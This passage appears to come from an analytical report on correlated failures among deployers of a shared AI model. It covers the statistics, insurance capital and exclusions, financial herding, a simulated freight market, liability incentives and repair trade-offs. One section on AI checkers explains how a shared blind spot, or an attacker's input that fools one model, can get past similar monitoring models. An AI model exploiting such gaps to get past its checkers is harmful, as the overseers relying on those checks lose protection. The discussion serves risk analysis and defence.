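| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
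| Standard deviation of the yearly number | 1.0 | 9.9 |

A good record is weak evidence that the shared system is safe. The system has an 82% chance of running for 20 years without a failure, so it would probably look much safer than the independent systems, which average one failure a year.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. For *n* deployers with failure probability *p* and a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

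*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each deployer contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of deployers adds a covariance of *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance 10.9 times as large and raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 3.3.

Adding deployers makes the share that fails more predictable if their failures are independent, but hardly helps if they are correlated. These are the standard deviations of that share, in percentage points, around an average of 1%:

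| Number of deployers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and shows that adding more agents cannot reduce this below a certain minimum. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and half of that risk comes from a flaw they all share. In the worst 1% of years, at least half the agents fail on average, whether there are a hundred or a million. The result is mathematical and does not estimate how often real agents share such a flaw.

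The correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst year can be. Here are two ways for 100 deployers to have a 1% failure rate and a correlation of about 0.1:

- Once in 1,000 years, a shared flaw hits all 100. Otherwise, each fails independently 0.9% of the time.
- In about 9% of years, conditions are difficult and each deployer independently has an 11% chance of failing. In other years, nobody fails.

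Ten or more deployers fail together about once in 1,000 years in the first case and about once in 16 years in the second. But all of them are only ever likely to fail together in the first case. The correlations between leading models' errors in tests, often around 0.4 or higher, therefore cannot show how large a joint failure might be. They are also based on wrong answers to test questions, which may coincide more or less often than serious failures.

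### Why insurers care

An insurer can cover rare losses because its customers seldom all have them in the same year. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose an insurer covers each of the 100 deployers for €1 million. If their failures are independent, €4 million is enough, because more than four failures occur in only about 0.3% of years. If failures are fully shared, the insurer needs €100 million.

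If investors require a return of 8% a year on that capital, a premium that covers this return and expected claims is €13,200 per customer for independent failures and €90,000 for shared ones. Expected claims are €10,000 per customer in both cases. Spreading the risk across other insurers reduces the difference only if their customers depend on different models.

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the study's two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation, as the study uses the term, means that separate systems can fail alike because they have similar data, architecture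 or decision logic, even without a common provider. The correlated errors discussed so far can come from either mechanism.

Outages and shared flaws call for different precautions. If a shared provider goes offline, its customers notice, and those with a second provider can switch. If a shared model is flawed, the systems keep running and give similar wrong answers, so customers may not know when to switch. Zurich expects such a pattern to emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at separate organisations. A group claim could therefore be one of the first signs of a shared flaw, although many such flaws never reach a court.

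The study sorts risks by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

| Zone | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses with understandable causes | One shop's chatbot quotes a wrong price |
| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies | A widely used model goes offline |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | A lender cannot explain why its model refused a borrower |
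| 4 | Systemic losses whose causes and size nobody can determine in advance | Models at many banks misjudge a new kind of crisis |

The examples are illustrations that don't come from the study. Existing insurance can in principle cover risks in the first zone. A risk can move between zones, for instance when more companies adopt the same model or get better at recovering from its failure.

The study is based on expert opinion, gathered in interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The study's four zones are conceptual and have no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). Since 72% of the interviewees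 work for an insurer that has to price these risks, the study is better evidence of what worries insurers than of how large the danger is.

Its main example of a shared dependency is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI. A faulty update to the company's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices worldwide. The case shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can spread, but it belongs to the second zone because engineers soon knew the cause.

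### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they cannot price. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the wording.

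Cyber insurers seem to have been more cautious about excluding AI. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and others were mostly explaining how their current policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions. Cyber coverage would not help much with a faulty hiring model, because it mainly covers attacks and outages. A discrimination claim would more often fall under a policy for employment disputes or professional mistakes.

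Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. The paper warns that flaws in widely used foundation models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. An insurer can limit its exposure to earthquakes by covering buildings in different regions, but to limit its exposure to a flawed model, it would need to know which of its customers use that model, and the customers may not know themselves.

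When insurance excludes a loss, the deployer has to pay for it, or the injured person goes without compensation if the deployer can't afford to. Losing cover gives a deployer a reason to use AI more carefully, but a blanket exclusion applies equally to deployers with an unusual model and those with the most popular one. A premium that depended on the model would give deployers more reason to diversify.

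The Zurich study treats rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, though they could also have more ordinary causes, such as a lack of past claims data. For the largest losses, the study suggests arrangements between insurers and governments, like those for terrorism and natural disasters. A government guarantee would keep cover available, but a free one would also weaken the incentive to avoid depending on one model.

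### Harm without an error

Identical decisions can cause damage even if each would be sensible on its own. Suppose a million people each hold €10,000 of the same shares, and other investors will buy about €100 million of those shares a day without the price falling much. On a normal day 1% of the holders sell €100 million of shares in total, which the market can absorb. If all million holders use the same AI adviser and it recommends selling after bad news, they try to sell €10 billion. The price collapses, and most people get far less than the adviser assumed.

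*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), an October paper on AI agents that manage people's wealth, identifies three ingredients of such a crash: a common formula, overlapping investments and automatic selling to reduce risk. The common formula might once have been a strategy chosen by a few institutions, but with AI agents it is the foundation model used by millions of clients. The paper cites a finding that two leading models' measures of market sentiment correlated at 0.78.

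Correlated errors matter more when more people act on the advice. In a survey cited in the paper, 62% of investors reported using AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. A person who asks a chatbot about a company may do nothing afterwards, whereas an agent with permission to trade can sell within seconds.

Financial instability can also arise without a shared flaw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed several AI agents in simulated financial systems and found substantial fragility, although nobody had told the agents to destabilise the systems. In a bank run, for example, each depositor has good reason to withdraw money if others are about to. Agents using different models could still start a run, and a rule such as deposit insurance might prevent one better than a wider variety of models would.

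### How market rules limit a shared preference

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested what happens when a market can react to a preference that AI models share. In its simulated market, fifty AI agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hired lorries from twenty carriers over thirty days.

1. Each agent saw a list of carriers with their prices and information about their reliability, and ranked three of them.
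2. The platform offered the load to the first choice. If that carrier was full, it tried the second and then the third.
3. If all three were full, nobody moved the load and the customer paid a penalty for the delay.
4. Carriers changed their prices overnight according to demand.
5. In the version with live ratings, a carrier's rating reflected reviews of its completed deliveries, so a carrier that nobody used received no new reviews.

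Choosing among the same twenty carriers, agents using OpenAI's model sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 first-day requests to one carrier. That carrier was also the most common first choice of agents using Anthropic's and Google's models. It was probably a reasonable choice because it combined a low price with high reliability, but it could not serve everyone who chose it.

The price rule then spread the demand. If *d* is the amount of freight offered to a carrier in a day and *Q* is its capacity, its next price is

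new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (*d*/*Q* − 1)]

within a lower and an upper limit. An average load weighed 16 tons, so 38 loads came to about 608 tons, while even the largest carrier could take only 70. The formula implies a price rise of at least 77% overnight, unless the carrier reached the upper limit. Agents responded by trying cheaper carriers, including new ones without ratings. Within thirty days, the new carriers' ratings were close to their true reliability.

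The number of carriers the platform listed also mattered. For two of the three companies' models, business became much more concentrated once agents could choose from more than about ten carriers. Shorter lists, drawn at random for each agent, kept many agents from seeing the same favourite. For Anthropic's model, concentration stayed about the same at every list length.

Ezaki and colleagues then compared four changes to the market:

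| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | Concentration fell by a third, and customers' net benefit doubled |
| Use a mix of all three companies' models | No clear effect |
| Shuffle the order of the list | No clear effect |
| Show how popular each carrier is | No clear effect |

Mixing models was unlikely to help when all three favoured the same carrier. The simulation ran only five to ten times for each set of conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. A carrier's reliability affected only what the agents saw, not how well it delivered, so the results do not show how much harm a shared mistake about quality would cause.

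The comparison with hiring is useful mainly because hiring often lacks these corrections. A fixed pass mark does not move when a screening model rejects too many people, and an applicant with a low score cannot attract employers by accepting lower pay. In such a market, a shared preference could last until someone changed the model.

AI agents may also be bad at correcting the problem themselves. Ezaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer, in which language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, while human players varied theirs.

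### One model checking another

Many safety plans use one AI model to check another's work before anyone acts on it. The check protects people only from errors that the second model can see:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(checker misses it | error)

Suppose a model makes an error in 1,000 of 100,000 cases, and each checker normally misses 10% of errors. In the right-hand column below, half the errors come from a blind spot that the model and every checker share.

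| Number of checkers | Undetected errors if checkers miss errors independently | Undetected errors with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 550 |
| 2 | 10 | 505 |
| 3 | 1 | About 500 |

A deployer who assumed that three checkers missed errors independently would expect one undetected error but actually have about 500. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring the number below 500. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* makes a similar argument about groups of AI agents. The problem also affects models from different companies if similar training has given them the same blind spot. Their agreement can make matters worse by persuading people to drop other checks.

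The figures for independent errors also apply only when errors occur by accident, but an attacker can look for an input that gets past both models. An attacker who finds wording that makes one model approve a fraudulent payment can try it on the model's checker, and a similar checker is more likely to accept it. The average overlap in errors on ordinary cases is therefore a poor measure of protection against attacks.

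A different kind of check can be more useful than a better model. A limit on payment size, for instance, works even if every model has misunderstood the request. A human reviewer can also catch what models miss, provided they form a view before seeing the models' answer. Comparing decisions with later results, where available, can reveal a kind of error that all the checkers miss.

A shared blind spot matters more as AI systems gain permission to act. A person who reads every recommendation has at least a chance of stopping a bad one. Business Quarter points out that a system authorised to start transactions or change records can do harm before anyone reviews its output. If many deployers give the same model that authority, they may all need to reverse its actions at the same time.

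### Does liability correct the risk?

Liability gives each deployer a reason to avoid errors, but not to avoid making the same errors as everyone else. Suppose 100 deployers all use model A, which has a 1% chance each year of failing them all at once. Model B has a 1.1% chance of failing each year and shares no flaws with A. If each failure costs a deployer €1 million in compensation, it expects to pay €10,000 a year with A and €11,000 with B, so it chooses A.

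Now suppose emergency services can cope with ten failures a year, and each further failure causes €1 million of harm to people who have no claim against any deployer. If all 100 use A, that harm averages €900,000 a year (1% of 90 × €1 million). Moving one deployer to B would reduce the harm by about €10,000 a year but cost that deployer €1,000. No deployer has a financial reason to switch, although almost everyone would be better off if some did.

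Courts would find it hard to hold a deployer liable for the wider harm. If it had chosen model B, the other 99 deployers would still have failed, so its choice made only a small difference. Many courts also treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so choosing the most popular model can help a deployer's defence. Competition adds to the problem because a company that fails alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if every rival fails too, customers have no better company to switch to.

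A group claim could put the combined costs on the vendor, which gains from every sale and can influence how much its models have in common. But the vendor may not be able to pay. If A's vendor has €20 million, it can cover only a fifth of the €100 million owed when A fails. Its expected payment is then €200,000 a year, compared with expected losses of €1 million.

Limited assets can make shared failures cheaper for the vendor. If it gave each customer a separate model, and each failed independently 1% of the time, it would expect to pay about €1 million a year and could almost always pay in full. With one shared model, it would go bankrupt in a year when the model failed and avoid paying the other €80 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce this advantage, since an insurer would charge more for the shared model, but insurers would have to be willing to offer the cover.

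Contracts can further limit how much a vendor pays. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the 2024 outage and sued CrowdStrike over losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Contracts between companies do not normally bind the people an error injures.

Liability can still reduce how often a model fails, which lowers both the average loss and the chance of a joint failure, but it does less to encourage deployers to use different models. A regulator that wanted this variety would have to require it directly, for example by limiting how many hospitals in one region may depend on the same model, or charge deployers more for using a model that many others already use.

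### When sharing is safer

Sharing a model also has safety benefits. A vendor with many customers can afford more testing and can fix a fault for all of them at once. Suppose a fault causes a failure at each deployer about once every 100 days, people notice it immediately, and an engineer can repair it in a day. If 100 deployers share the model, the first failure comes after about a day and one more happens during the repair, for a total of about two. If each deployer has its own model with its own version of the fault, each model must fail at least once before anyone repairs it. That makes 100 failures, plus about one more during the repairs.

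A shared model may also be more accurate. If it halves each deployer's failure rate, it halves the expected number of failures, however correlated they are. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, accepts that AI makes individual employees more accurate on average but warns that their remaining errors coincide. Hatmi cites an analysis of 379 experimental conditions in which AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced the diversity of the group's work by 0.86. These figures are for creative tasks, so they do not show how much variety organisations lose when they use AI to make decisions about people.

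Whether a shared fault can be corrected before it does widespread harm depends partly on whether failures are visible and arrive one at a time. If a navigation error sends one driver down a closed road, it can be corrected before most other drivers get there. The vendor of a faulty hiring model seldom gets such a warning. And if a market crash or an attack triggers a fault everywhere within an hour, a repair that takes a day will come too late.

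Quick repairs also carry a risk, because a vendor that can update every copy at once can break them all with one faulty update. The CrowdStrike outage began with an update meant to improve security. If the vendor first sent an update to 1% of devices and checked whether they kept working, such a mistake would reach about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. However, the other 99% would wait longer for protection from the fault that the update corrects.
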